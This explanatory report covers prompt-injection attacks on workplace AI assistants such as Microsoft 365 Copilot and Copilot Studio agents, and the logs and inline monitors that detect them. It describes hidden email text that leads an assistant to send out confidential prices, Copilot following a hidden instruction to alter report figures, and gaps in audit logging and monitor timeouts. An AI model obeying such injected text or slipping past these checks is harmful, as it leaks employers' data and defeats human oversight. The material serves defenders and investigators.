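# Security monitoring and governance of workplace AI assistants: detecting prompt attacks and unusual behaviour

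## How workplace assistants work and how hidden instructions reach them

A workplace assistant, or copilot, is an AI system built into office software that answers questions and carries out tasks using an organisation's own data. The best documented, Microsoft 365 Copilot, works inside Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An employee can ask it to recap a missed meeting, draft a report from older ones or find out what a customer agreed to last spring. The answers come from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word.

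A workplace assistant reads the employee's mailbox and shared folders, which contain some text written by outsiders. An outsider who expects the assistant to read an email can include instructions meant for the model rather than the employee. If the model follows them instead of the employee's request, the prompt injection has succeeded. The assistants' makers and several security companies offer products that watch for these attacks and other unusual activity. How much such a product can detect depends primarily on where it operates between the employee's question and the assistant's answer.

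### From question to answer

According to Microsoft's public description of Copilot, which dates from February 2026, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The employee types a request, the prompt, in an app such as Word.
2. Copilot searches for material that bears on the prompt and adds what it finds. The term for this is grounding. The search goes through Microsoft Graph, the gateway to a company's mail, files, chats and calendars.
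3. The enlarged prompt goes to the language model, which writes a reply.
4. Copilot processes the reply before showing it. It may query Microsoft Graph again, and it runs content classifiers along with security, compliance and privacy checks.

So the model receives one long piece of text for each request, and the employee's ten words may be surrounded by thousands written by other people. The employee only partly controls which other people's words are included. Microsoft's help pages explain that a switch called Work IQ controls whether Copilot may use work data at all. Once it is on, Copilot can choose sources by itself. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot searched the user's cloud storage while drafting a quarterly report. It pulled in a malicious file, a market analysis stored outside the folder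 that held the other sources.

Copilot can retrieve only what the signed-in employee could open anyway. Microsoft stresses in its architecture guide that running inside the company's systems does not give Copilot a company-wide view. If the company has set its permissions correctly, an engineer's assistant cannot read the payroll files that a payroll clerk's assistant can.

### Assistants that act

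The steps above end with text on a screen, but many assistants can now do more through tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a request to run a function, such as searching files or sending an email, and ordinary software carries it out. An assistant that works through a task with a series of these calls is usually called an agent. The line between agents and assistants that only answer is not sharp, since the latter may also use tool calls to search. Unlike a search, though, sending a message changes something outside the conversation.

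Microsoft's office agent, Copilot Cowork, is now generally available for work accounts. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (August 2026) says that it can draft and send email, post in Teams, edit documents and manage the calendar. It can also run prompts on a schedule. Cowork asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending a message, but in the preview version that Microsoft documented in April 2026, an employee could tell it not to ask again about similar actions in the same conversation. For scheduled tasks, Cowork may collect the approvals at setup so that the task can run unattended. A daily briefing may therefore process a stranger's email unattended, under an approval that the employee gave before the stranger wrote it.

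### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user types the manipulative text. Microsoft calls this a user prompt injection attack, or UPIA, and flags it in logs as a jailbreak. The user may be an employee trying to get around the assistant's rules or an intruder who has taken over an employee's account.

In an indirect injection, which Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA), the malicious instructions are in something the assistant reads, and the user is the victim. Besides email, Microsoft (2025) lists web pages, shared documents and the results of tool calls as carriers, and points out that a plain text file is enough. An employee may see nothing wrong, because the model can read text that is invisible on the page.

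Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, would use it only for attacks that mix trusted and untrusted content, and call the user's own tricks jailbreaking. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss the problem as a chatbot embarrassing its maker. Microsoft's usage is more common in product documentation, but Willison's distinction matters for monitoring because the two cases need different work from a detector (a program that judges whether a piece of text or a proposed action is a prompt attack). Few employees have an honest reason to tell an assistant to disregard its rules, but business email consists largely of people telling each other to do things, so instructions in an email are not suspicious in themselves.

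### Why the model confuses the two

Programmers solved a similar problem in older software called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The solution was to send the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database can never run the contents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way. A model has no separate channel for commands. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one.

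Makers label the text with tags that mark which parts come from the user and which from, say, a web page, but a passage's style can override its label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes that read a model's internal state and estimate which source the model attributes a passage to. In one test on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, they took passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning and tagged them as the user's. The probe still gave an average probability of 85% that the passages were the model's reasoning and 2% that they were the user's. Greater confusion also predicted more successful attacks. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

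Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that the weakness is not just a matter of poor training. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for its operator's instructions and for a stranger's email. Imagine an ideal judge who must guess from the numbers alone which of the two a piece of text came from. If both are equally likely, the judge's lowest possible error rate is

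½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of numbers) to 1 (they never overlap). At a TV of 0.9, the best judge is still wrong one time in twenty. The error disappears only if there is no overlap at all, and at the point of entry there is bound to be some, because the word "send" gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where the surrounding words have altered the numbers, the proof assumes an overlap. The measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that this is a fair assumption.

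The theorem shows that safeguards inside the model cannot guarantee protection against attacks. It does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it does not apply to designs in which a separate program decides which tools the model may use.

Attacks now succeed much less often than they did. In July 2026 results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, as The Decoder reported. The rate for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol was 20.0%, according to *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). Anthropic has since described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

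Even two per cent is risky for an employer, because an outsider can send the same email to every address in the company and needs only one success. Not every assistant runs the best-scoring model, either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that in December 2026 researchers disclosed three Copilot flaws, since patched, that rested on the same failure to tell untrusted content from instructions. OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

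### Permissions and the three conditions for theft

Access permissions limit the damage from a prompt injection, but they do not fully contain the problem. Microsoft notes in its security documentation that an attacker who injects a prompt can reach only what the user can reach. For example, an injection into a trainee's session cannot reach board papers that the trainee has no permission to open.

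An assistant following hidden instructions can still reach everything the trainee using it can read. The permission system checks the employee's identity against the file's access list, and that check passes even when the request to open the file originated with someone else. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because a party without privileges gets it to use its own on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is sound, but an assistant that obeyed it could not read a stranger's email and search the company's contracts in the same session, which is much of what employers buy it for.

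Willison's three conditions for data theft are a more practical test. An assistant is exposed when it combines

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, and
- some way of communicating with the outside.

An assistant that reads a work inbox has access to private data and is exposed to untrusted content by design, so makers have concentrated on the third condition, a way to send data out, which security specialists call exfiltration. Willison observed that vendors almost always fixed reported attacks by blocking the route the data took. There are many such routes, and Microsoft's list includes an image that the user's browser fetches automatically from an outside address, a link that the user clicks, and a tool call that writes to a public site. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a looser version with two conditions, in which the attacker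 needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context).

The looser version also covers harms other than theft. In the Word test that The Hacker News described, the hidden instruction made Copilot halve every financial figure in the report, which did not require any data to leave the company.

### A supplier's email and six places to look

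Suppose an intruder has taken over the mailbox of a small supplier that sells valves to a manufacturer. The intruder sends the manufacturer an email about a late delivery, with hidden text that instructs an AI assistant to look up what the manufacturer pays competing suppliers and send the prices to an outside address. Priya, who works in purchasing, never opens the email, but she asks her assistant to summarize her inbox. The assistant retrieves forty messages, including this one, and the model treats the hidden text as part of its task. Priya is allowed to see the prices, so the search succeeds.

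The case is invented, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a similar set-up for a real flaw in Copilot, where the attacker had no access to the assistant and could only send mail. A monitor could look for the attack at six points.

1. Incoming content. The email passes the company's mail filter before it reaches Priya's mailbox. Microsoft's mail security product, Defender for Office 365, can block injected emails here. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) compares it with a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, which keeps Copilot from using external email, including mail that has already arrived. That rule would have protected the prices, and it would also have dropped every genuine supplier from the summary. As for filters, OpenAI says that they usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is about as hard as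 spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

2. Prompt. Priya's request is harmless. A detector that reads only prompts can catch direct injection, but it has nothing to find here.

3. Retrieved items. The assistant is about to add the forty emails to the prompt, and this is the last chance to remove the passage before the model reads it. Copilot's XPIA classifiers look for injections in this material. A check at this point can also cover files and web pages that never went through the mail filter.

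4. Tool call. The model asks for a search of supplier contracts. The search is ordinary in itself, and what is odd is that a request for an inbox summary led to it. A monitor has to see both to notice. If the assistant is an agent, a further call may try to email the prices out, and an approval dialog may stop it. David C also advises watching for failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack working.

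5. Output. The reply may contain the prices, perhaps inside the address of a link or image. Software can strip out addresses that lead to unknown sites. The prices alone prove little, because Priya may see them.

6. Network request. The prices leave the company when some program contacts the outside address. It may be Priya's browser, whose traffic the company can inspect, or a server belonging to the assistant's maker, whose traffic it generally cannot. OpenAI runs a check here for ChatGPT, called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It then asks the user to confirm or blocks the request. A check of this kind can work without recognising the injection at all.

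Some attacks would get past most of these. The intruder could have written openly that the supplier has a new bank account. There would be no hidden passage or strange search to detect, and the summary would repeat the account number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that false data can end up in a tool call this way even when an agent follows no outside instructions. If Priya's agent also prepared her payments, it would fill in the intruder's account number.

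## What the logs record and whether they are complete

If someone at the manufacturer suspects that the supplier's email did harm, the first place to look is the audit log, which records who used the assistant, when, and which resources it opened. Microsoft 365 writes an entry for each exchange with Copilot and keeps it in Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools. Once a company turns on auditing, these entries need no further setup.

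### One exchange, field by field

Microsoft calls the entries for its own assistants CopilotInteraction records. The table below describes the main fields as Microsoft's audit documentation defines them, with invented values for Priya's inbox summary. The layout of the values follows the sample records in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*.

| Field | What it records | Priya's request |
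|---|---|---|
| UserId | The signed-in employee | priya@manufacturer.example |
| CreationTime | Date and time | 12 November 2026, 08:41:07 |
| ClientIP, ClientRegion | Network address and region | 192.0.2.14, GB |
| AppHost | The program in which the employee used Copilot | Outlook |
| Contexts | The file, chat or meeting the employee was in | Empty |
| ThreadId | The conversation to which the exchange belongs | A long identifier |
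| Messages | An ID for the prompt and for each response | Prompt: JailbreakDetected = false. One response |
| AccessedResources | The items Copilot opened in order to answer | Supplier's email: Read, XPIADetected = true. "Supplier prices.xlsx": Read, label Confidential, XPIADetected = false. 39 other emails: Read, XPIADetected = false |
| AISystemPlugin | Plugins (add-on functions) in use | Empty |
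| ModelTransparencyDetails | The model's name, version and publisher | One model |

Investigators need the AccessedResources field most. For each item, it gives an identifier, a location, the action (usually read, create or modify) and whether the action succeeded. If a company policy blocked Copilot from accessing the item, the entry names the policy. The table shows the sensitivity label as "Confidential", but a real record has the label's ID, which somebody has to look up.

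A search of the list of accessed resources alone can still miss a document. In one of Microsoft's samples, from December 2023, an employee uses Copilot in Word with a document open. The list is empty, and the document appears only under Contexts.

Copilot's audit records leave out some useful facts, which may be in other logs or not recorded at all. Microsoft notes in its training material that the audit details don't identify the device. Sign-in logs can provide that information. In *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Rod Soto of the software company Splunk describes using them to see that one person had reached Copilot from both a Mac and a Windows machine. The resource list also has no field for when Copilot opened each item. Priya's record would show that Copilot read the supplier's email and the price list during the same exchange, but not that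 the email caused the search.

Agents also generate other kinds of log entry. Microsoft's list of typical events for Copilot Cowork includes starting a conversation, running a scheduled prompt, starting a browser task and creating a file. The list does not include sending an email, the step that would take the prices out of the company, so an investigator would probably have to look for the message in the mail system's records.

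### What the two attack flags mean

The JailbreakDetected flag marks a suspected direct injection, so it is attached to a message, while XPIADetected marks a suspected indirect injection and is attached to a resource. Priya typed nothing suspicious, so JailbreakDetected is false. XPIADetected marks one of the forty emails, which leaves the investigator much less to read.

Both flags are yes-or-no values, with no score and no copy of the suspect passage. A true value is a reason to look further. Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for investigators treats a true JailbreakDetected as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack, according to the trade publication TechInformed. The documentation for XPIADetected says the flag means that Copilot's checks detected an attack in the resource, but it doesn't specify whether Copilot then removed the passage or the model acted on it.

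A false value is weaker evidence than a true one, because a harmless email and an attack that the classifiers missed look the same in the log. If the classifiers had missed the supplier's email, Priya's record would list forty emails and a price list, all flagged false. A reviewer would need to know that she had asked for an inbox summary to see that the price list was out of place, and the record does not contain her prompt.

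The formal schema in Microsoft's events overview, which defines the fields for software that imports the records, includes neither flag. A monitoring tool built from that schema alone could discard both.

### Where the text of the conversation is

Microsoft has been inconsistent about whether the audit log contains prompts. *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025), an August 2025 post on Microsoft's security community blog, lists "prompt content" among the audit log's contents, but later notes under known gaps that analysts who query the resulting records won't see the prompt or the response. The Cowork documentation likewise describes the log as capturing prompts and responses, but later explains that their text is in the user's mailbox.

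The more specific documents show that the audit log does not contain the full conversation. For agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants, Microsoft specifies that the log has only the ID of the conversation's transcript, not its text. The June 2026 playbook, as quoted by TechInformed, says, "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." So the log records that Priya sent a prompt and gives the prompt's ID, but her words are stored elsewhere.

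The text of prompts and responses is stored in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, a guide by a Microsoft employee, davidrobbins (2026). Investigators can retrieve it with eDiscovery, a search tool for collecting evidence in legal cases, which can export whole conversations. They can also use Data Security Posture Management for AI (DSPM for AI), a part of Purview that can display the text alongside the audit event. This display may be why people believe that the audit log contains the text. For Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft promises only that DSPM for AI "attempts to retrieve" the text, and it does not log some of the channels people use to reach these agents.

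Soto gives two reasons for keeping the text of prompts separate from the general log. Prompts can contain personal or confidential information that the administrators who read that log should not see. And if the log contained prompts, an intruder who took over an administrator's account could read the company's secrets there. He compares this to how the log handles email, leaving out the subject line and body. The protection is only partial, since a file name like "Redundancies, spring.docx" reveals a lot even without the prompt. Who should be able to read the text is a separate decision for the employer.

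For an investigation, the main consequence is that the record and the text can be kept for different lengths of time. The company's retention policies determine how long Microsoft keeps the text, and under a zero-day policy Microsoft doesn't keep it at all. In June 2026 Microsoft extended companies' existing Copilot policies to every supported Copilot app. A company with a zero-day policy would know that Priya used Copilot at 08:41 but could not find out what she asked.

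### Copies in Defender and Sentinel

Searching the log by hand in Purview can be slow. In Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, systems engineer Tobias Asböck describes a search of ninety days of records that took three hours and twenty minutes on one day and seven minutes on another. Security teams therefore copy the records into tools that search them continuously and can raise alerts.

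Microsoft offers two such destinations. In Defender XDR, its product for detecting and investigating attacks, the records appear in a table called CloudAppEvents if the company has also connected Defender for Cloud Apps. In Sentinel, which gathers logs from across a company's systems, they appear in a table called CopilotActivity. *The Microsoft Copilot Data Connector for Microsoft Sentinel* (Lowe, 2026) announced the connector that fills this table as a public preview in February 2026. The connector also brings in scheduled prompts and changes to plugins and settings, and Microsoft charges for the data the connector takes in. Both tables draw on the same audit log, so neither adds the missing text. Splunk and other outside products can collect the log through an interface that Microsoft provides.

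A copy of a log can lack records that the original still has. Graslie (2026) warns in *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You*, a guide for the training organisation SANS, that Copilot's audit activity will be missing from a customer's tools if nobody has subscribed to the Audit.General feed. OfficeActivity, a common Sentinel table, covers only about 40% of the log's activity by default. In both cases analysts see fewer rows but no error message, so they have no reason to suspect a gap unless they know how many rows to expect.

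Logs are also deleted as they age. Microsoft keeps audit logs for 180 days by default, depending on the customer's licence and settings, and Asböck gives a limit of 365 days for the E5 licence. If the manufacturer discovered the intruder in the supplier's mailbox only in the eighth month of the intrusion, the default log would no longer go back to the beginning. A copy in Sentinel's data lake, its cheaper long-term storage, could still cover the whole period.

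Purview can also log the use of other companies' assistants, but an administrator has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing first. Microsoft charges by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days. It names ChatGPT Enterprise and the enterprise version of Anthropic's Claude among the apps that Purview covers. Google's Gemini is not named and would come under "other AI apps". According to Microsoft's guidance on retention, Purview keeps the text of prompts to apps like these only if the company has a collection policy that captures content. For apps that a company has not deployed itself, the records come from checks on the browser or the network, so they depend on how well those checks cover employees' devices. An employer whose staff use both Copilot and ChatGPT could therefore have months of records for Copilot and none for ChatGPT.

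### Files that the log did not name

Outsiders who compared the audit log with their own actions have repeatedly noticed missing entries. In April 2024, Office 365 for IT Pros (2024), a guide for administrators, found that using Copilot in Outlook left no audit events, although Microsoft's usage reports counted the same activity. That month, Microsoft announced that it would make Copilot conversations in Outlook available to eDiscovery.

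In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found a more serious gap. While generating audit entries to test a feature his company was developing, he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without the log showing that it had opened one. He then found that a user could cause this deliberately by wording a request in a certain way, although Copilot still respected permissions. Korman explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that when Copilot opens a file, the file normally appears only in the CopilotInteraction record and not as an access by the user, so no other log entry showed that it had been opened.

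Korman reported the flaw on July 4. By July 10 Copilot's behaviour had changed, though Microsoft's case tracker still showed the company trying to reproduce the problem. On August 2 Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on August 17 and that he could publish the next day.

Korman asked when the flaw would get a CVE number, which would identify it in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Microsoft replied that it issues these numbers when customers have to act, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman pointed out that this was not the company's policy. *Toward greater transparency* (2024) had committed Microsoft to issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. Microsoft then told him that it had rated this flaw "important", one step below critical. On a call on August 14, it added that it had no plans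 to tell customers about the flaw.

The second answer fits the 2024 policy, as Korman concedes, but the policy is poorly suited to a flaw in a log. When Microsoft repairs an ordinary weakness in a cloud service, the repair protects every customer at once, leaving them little to do. Repairing a log does not restore the entries it failed to write earlier. A hospital that uses the log to show who opened patient files, or a company that has offered it as evidence in court, needs to know that entries from that period may be missing. The industry rules that Microsoft quoted in its 2024 post encourage disclosure when a flaw "requires action or risk assessment" by someone other than the supplier, which seems to describe this case well.

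Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many entries are missing. Korman thinks any company using Copilot before August 18, 2025 probably has an incomplete log, because he first ran into the problem by accident. However, he had no screenshot of that first occurrence and gives no estimate of how often the problem happened. heise's *AI assistant* reported that Michael Bargury, a founder of the AI security company Zenity, had already shown the fault at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

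The fix appears to work. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, reports that a request of the same kind, made after the August update, produced an audit record listing the files Copilot had consulted. This was one test by one administrator, but it is enough to show that Microsoft closed the known route. The test also suggests that the copy of the conversation in the user's mailbox now includes a list of the files consulted, which gives investigators a second place to check.

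### Changes to agents that left no trace

Korman's gap concerned what employees did with Copilot. Researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, found another in the records of what people did to agents. They were studying Copilot Studio in August 2025 when they noticed that some changes to an agent's settings produced no events. They made a new agent, performed a series of actions that Microsoft documents as logged, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) lists four kinds of action that were missing:

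- changing how an agent checks who is using it,
- changing whether it logs its conversations to App Insights, a separate Microsoft monitoring service,
- sharing it with other users, and
- publishing a new version.

Someone with editing rights could have opened a Copilot Studio agent to anonymous visitors and switched off the separate log of its conversations without either change appearing in the audit log. The audit log would also have omitted the visitors, because Copilot Studio writes a CopilotInteraction record only for users who have signed in.

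Microsoft was more forthcoming this time and confirmed the problem within two weeks of Datadog's report on September 2. It rated the problem "important" and had fixed it by October 5. When Datadog tested again that month, all four events appeared. In November, the two that matter most to an investigator, changes to authentication and to conversation logging, were unreliable again. Microsoft announced a further fix for January 2026, and by the middle of January one of the two was appearing some of the time. On March 2, Microsoft reported that its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but the two events were still not appearing consistently when Datadog published its account on March 10.

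The disagreement is hard to judge from outside. Microsoft's engineers may have tested under conditions where the events do appear, and even Datadog saw them occasionally. An intermittent fault is arguably worse for a security team than a constant one, because a single successful test would convince the team that the logging works. A smaller problem is that Microsoft's current documentation gives the event for conversation logging a shorter name than the one in Datadog's searches, so an alert that looks for one exact name would miss the other.

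Records for other agents have been even less complete. Microsoft had promised in a notice that, from late 2025, it would record administrators' actions on agents, such as publishing, deploying and removing them. Asböck tested this in early 2026 and found such records only for agents made in Copilot Studio. He found none for Microsoft's ready-made agents, agents from other companies or agents built in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, even when he blocked those agents. He had been trying to trace the history of an agent that someone had deployed by mistake, but could not.

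### Investigating with an incomplete log

Microsoft (2026) recommends that investigators first establish who used the assistant and when, then what it opened, and then weigh warnings such as the injection flags. Investigators use the list of opened resources to judge how far the damage could extend. If an entry is missing, they judge the damage and weigh the warnings using an incomplete list.

If the price list were missing from Priya's record, the investigator would still find the flagged email, open it and see that it was an attack. But the log would show that Copilot read forty emails and nothing else. With nothing in the record to suggest otherwise, the investigator would reasonably conclude that the attack had failed, and the manufacturer wouldn't check whether its prices had leaked or warn the other suppliers.

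A log entry is therefore good evidence that Copilot opened a file, but a missing entry is much weaker evidence that it didn't, particularly for dates before August 18, 2025. An investigator who needs to show that something did not happen should look for support in the mailbox copy of the conversation or in network records.

Employers can also test their own logs, as Korman and Datadog did. A tester performs a known action, such as asking Copilot about a harmless test file or changing a test agent's settings, waits a day for the log entry to arrive, and then looks for it in both Purview and the security team's own tool. The test needs repeating, because Datadog's two events passed it and then went missing again within weeks.

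## Where monitoring can be placed: the deployment models

Copilot's audit records describe actions Copilot has already taken. A tool that reads them might have alerted the manufacturer that its supplier prices had leaked, but could not have prevented the leak. Security engineers call this out-of-band monitoring. Inline monitoring checks an action before it happens and can stop it. The check adds some delay, and somebody has to decide what happens when it is late or broken.

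Employers have limited choice about where to monitor an assistant, despite the number of products available. An outside product can inspect only what the assistant's maker passes to it, or what crosses devices and networks that the employer controls. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, the most useful time to inspect emails and files is after Copilot has gathered them but before the model processes them, and this stage takes place on Microsoft's servers.

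### Protection built into the assistant

The maker's own safeguards therefore have the most visibility. Microsoft groups its defences against indirect injection into prevention, detection and limiting the damage. Prevention includes hardened system prompts (the maker's standing instructions to the model) and Spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart from the rest. Microsoft uses its Prompt Shields tool for detection. To limit the damage, it relies on data permissions, user consent requests and deterministic blocking, in which ordinary code blocks certain actions whatever the model writes.

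Agents that companies create in Copilot Studio also have built-in protection, which blocks direct and indirect prompt injections by default, according to Microsoft's guide for administrators.

Other makers' assistants may require more work from the customer. Snowflake (2026), a data storage company, offers guardrails for its assistant CoWork that an administrator turns on for the whole account with one setting. ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2026) describes a guard that detects and logs attempts but lets the customer choose whether to block the response. A customer who chooses not to block could therefore log attacks without stopping them.

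Google screens text with Model Armor, a service included by default in its workplace assistant Gemini Enterprise since September 2025. That same month, Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* announced that the service automatically skips files and text over 4 MB, a size that a long scanned contract can easily exceed. In October 2026, Google Cloud added a version of the filter designed for emails, documents and other files in its office programs. It says this version is more accurate and raises fewer false alarms.

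The main drawback of built-in protection is that the customer learns little about how it works. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the customer mostly sees the two yes-or-no flags in the audit log.

### Reading the logs from outside

Out-of-band tools can turn those flags into alerts. Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps does this for Microsoft 365 Copilot once an administrator enables its Office connector. An analyst can then list every file that Copilot flagged for indirect injection and investigate from there.

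The alert repeats the verdict of Copilot's own classifier, so it isn't an independent check of the file. If the classifier failed to flag the supplier's email, a tool that reads only the audit log can't check the email again, because the log doesn't contain its text. Such a tool can add context, for example that nine other employees' assistants opened the same flagged file that week.

Log readers add no delay to anyone's work, and a fault in one cannot stop the assistant. However, the fault may go unnoticed, because a lack of alerts can mean either that a connector is broken or that there was nothing to report.

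### A check before each tool call

Copilot Studio has an interface through which an outside service can approve or block an agent's actions. Microsoft opened it as a public preview in September 2025. It scheduled general release for December 10 of that year, according to a copy of the notice from the IT firm itelio. The process is as follows:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. Before running the tool, the agent sends the details to the monitoring service.
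3. The service replies with allow or block.
4. The agent runs the tool, or it stops and tells the user that their message was blocked.

The agent repeats this for every tool call, so a task with eight calls involves eight checks. Microsoft's guide for developers lists what the agent sends each time:

- the user's latest message and the recent chat history,
- the outputs of tools that the agent has already used,
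- the agent's stated reason for choosing this tool,
- the tool's name and description, with the inputs that the agent proposes, and
- identifiers for the agent, the user, the conversation and whatever triggered the run.

The guide marks the chat history, the earlier outputs and the stated reason as optional, so a detector must be able to work without them. The user's identity is also optional, presumably because some agents start on a schedule or when an email arrives.

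In Microsoft's worked example, a user asks an agent to email a customer, then specifies John Doe. A lookup tool returns his address. The agent proposes an email to that address with a blind copy to an address at an unrelated domain, and gives as its reason that the user wants to notify a customer. The monitoring service blocks the call and returns a message saying that the blind-copy field contains a noncompliant address.

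Almost everything in this request is innocent. The conversation is ordinary, and the stated reason is true but incomplete. Nothing in the chat history or the lookup result shows where the second address came from, but the service can still check the recipients against the customer the user named or a list of company-approved domains. This check works regardless of how the instruction entered the request, although it would also block a legitimate blind copy to the company's outside accountant.

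A list of approved domains would not stop every version of the attack on the manufacturer. Suppose Priya used a purchasing agent built in Copilot Studio, and the hidden text contained an instruction to send the competitors' prices to the supplier's own mailbox, which the intruder controls. The manufacturer writes to that mailbox every week, so the supplier's domain would be on the list. To block the email, the service would have to detect the prices in the body, or detect that a request for an inbox summary had led to an outgoing message.

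The interface also has gaps that no provider can fill. The agent contacts the service only when it is about to use a tool, so an ordinary written answer goes to the user without this check. The interface covers only agents with generative orchestration, in which the model picks the tools as it goes. It excludes classic agents, which follow topics and action flows that their makers laid out by hand. A fixed flow gives an attacker less to steer, but a classic agent that forwards customer enquiries to a partner company would do so unchecked.

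Priya's Copilot in Outlook is not a Copilot Studio agent, so her real inbox summary would not trigger the check either. Microsoft is extending similar checks to more agents through Agent 365, its product for managing a company's agents. It announced a preview in which Defender evaluates the actions that agents attempt through Agent 365's tooling gateway. The August 2026 edition of *defender news*, a series of Microsoft product posts, listed real-time protection as generally available for customers with an Agent 365 licence.

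### What happens after one second

The monitoring service has one second to reply, including analysis and network travel in both directions. This limit favours simple rules and fast classifiers over a large model that reads the whole conversation.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when the service does not reply within one second. The launch post and the developers' guide both say that the agent treats a late reply as approval and runs the tool, so the check fails open. The administrators' guide describes a setting, "Set error behavior", for when the service returns an error or does not respond in time. By default, the agent continues, but the administrator can choose to block the query instead. A note later in the same guide says that the tool runs if no decision arrives within one second, but does not mention the setting.

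*Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, a setup guide from CrowdStrike, a security company that uses the interface, indicates that the setting does cover late replies, with Copilot Studio applying the administrator's chosen behaviour after one second. Microsoft may have added the setting after the launch without updating the older sentences. An employer that depends on blocking should test this. It could connect a test agent to a service that waits two seconds before replying, choose "block", and see whether the tool runs.

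If the agent continues by default, an outage at the provider removes the check from every connected agent without employees noticing. If the administrator has chosen to block, the same outage stops those agents whenever they need a tool. Blocking makes more sense for an agent that can send email or pay invoices than for one that searches the staff handbook. Administrators configure the check for each environment, a container for a group of agents, so these two agents would probably need separate environments.

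Copilot Studio logs each exchange with the monitoring service, and Microsoft suggests that administrators use these logs to judge how well the service performs. If the logs record late replies, administrators could start by counting them.

### Four products on the same interface

Providers that connect to this interface receive the same kinds of data, but they don't all analyse the same parts.

CrowdStrike's product, AIDR, analyses only the tool's name and inputs, although CrowdStrike also receives the user's message, the chat history and the earlier outputs. CrowdStrike explains that by the time Copilot Studio calls the service, the user has already submitted the prompt to the model. This is a fair reason not to try to block the prompt, but a weaker reason not to analyse it, because the prompt shows what the user asked for and so whether the tool call makes sense.

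AIDR could still catch the blind copy in Microsoft's example, because the address is one of the inputs. If Priya's agent were sending prices to the supplier's usual mailbox, detection would depend on whether the manufacturer had a policy that classed the prices as sensitive.

Some of AIDR's rules alter text instead of blocking it, but they can't do this in Copilot Studio, which accepts only a decision to allow or block the whole call. Instead, they report the problem and let the call through. An administrator who reused a masking rule from elsewhere might believe that AIDR was hiding card numbers when the agent was sending them out.

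Zenity's *Inline Prevention* describes a wider analysis, in which the product considers the prompt, the chat history, earlier tool outputs and the agent's reasoning along with the proposed tool call. The threats it lists include outside content that triggers unauthorised operations, which is indirect prompt injection. Zenity states that in Copilot Studio the product does not evaluate messages that don't lead to a tool call. On Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, it also checks prompts and responses, so a buyer has to ask about each platform separately.

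Zenity says that it inspects a tool's response before the response goes back to the user, which is hard to reconcile with the interface. Microsoft documents no call to the service after a tool has run, and CrowdStrike confirms that the call comes only before the tool runs. A provider therefore seems to receive a tool's output only when the agent proposes its next tool call. If the agent answers the user instead, the provider would not receive that output through this interface.

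Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company, gives two accounts of what its product analyses. Its setup guide, *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System*, describes analysing user prompts for malicious intent. In the company's announcement, *Prisma AIRS Integrates with Microsoft Copilot Studio for AI Security*, Agarwal and Leung (2025) write that the product also analyses the planned tool call, the chat history and details of the conversation, and that it would block, for example, an email to the wrong recipient. The difference matters because Priya's prompt was harmless, so a product that judged only prompts would have had no reason to stop her agent.

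The setup guide also supplies a test prompt that always produces a block. It can confirm that the connection works, but it does not test the detector.

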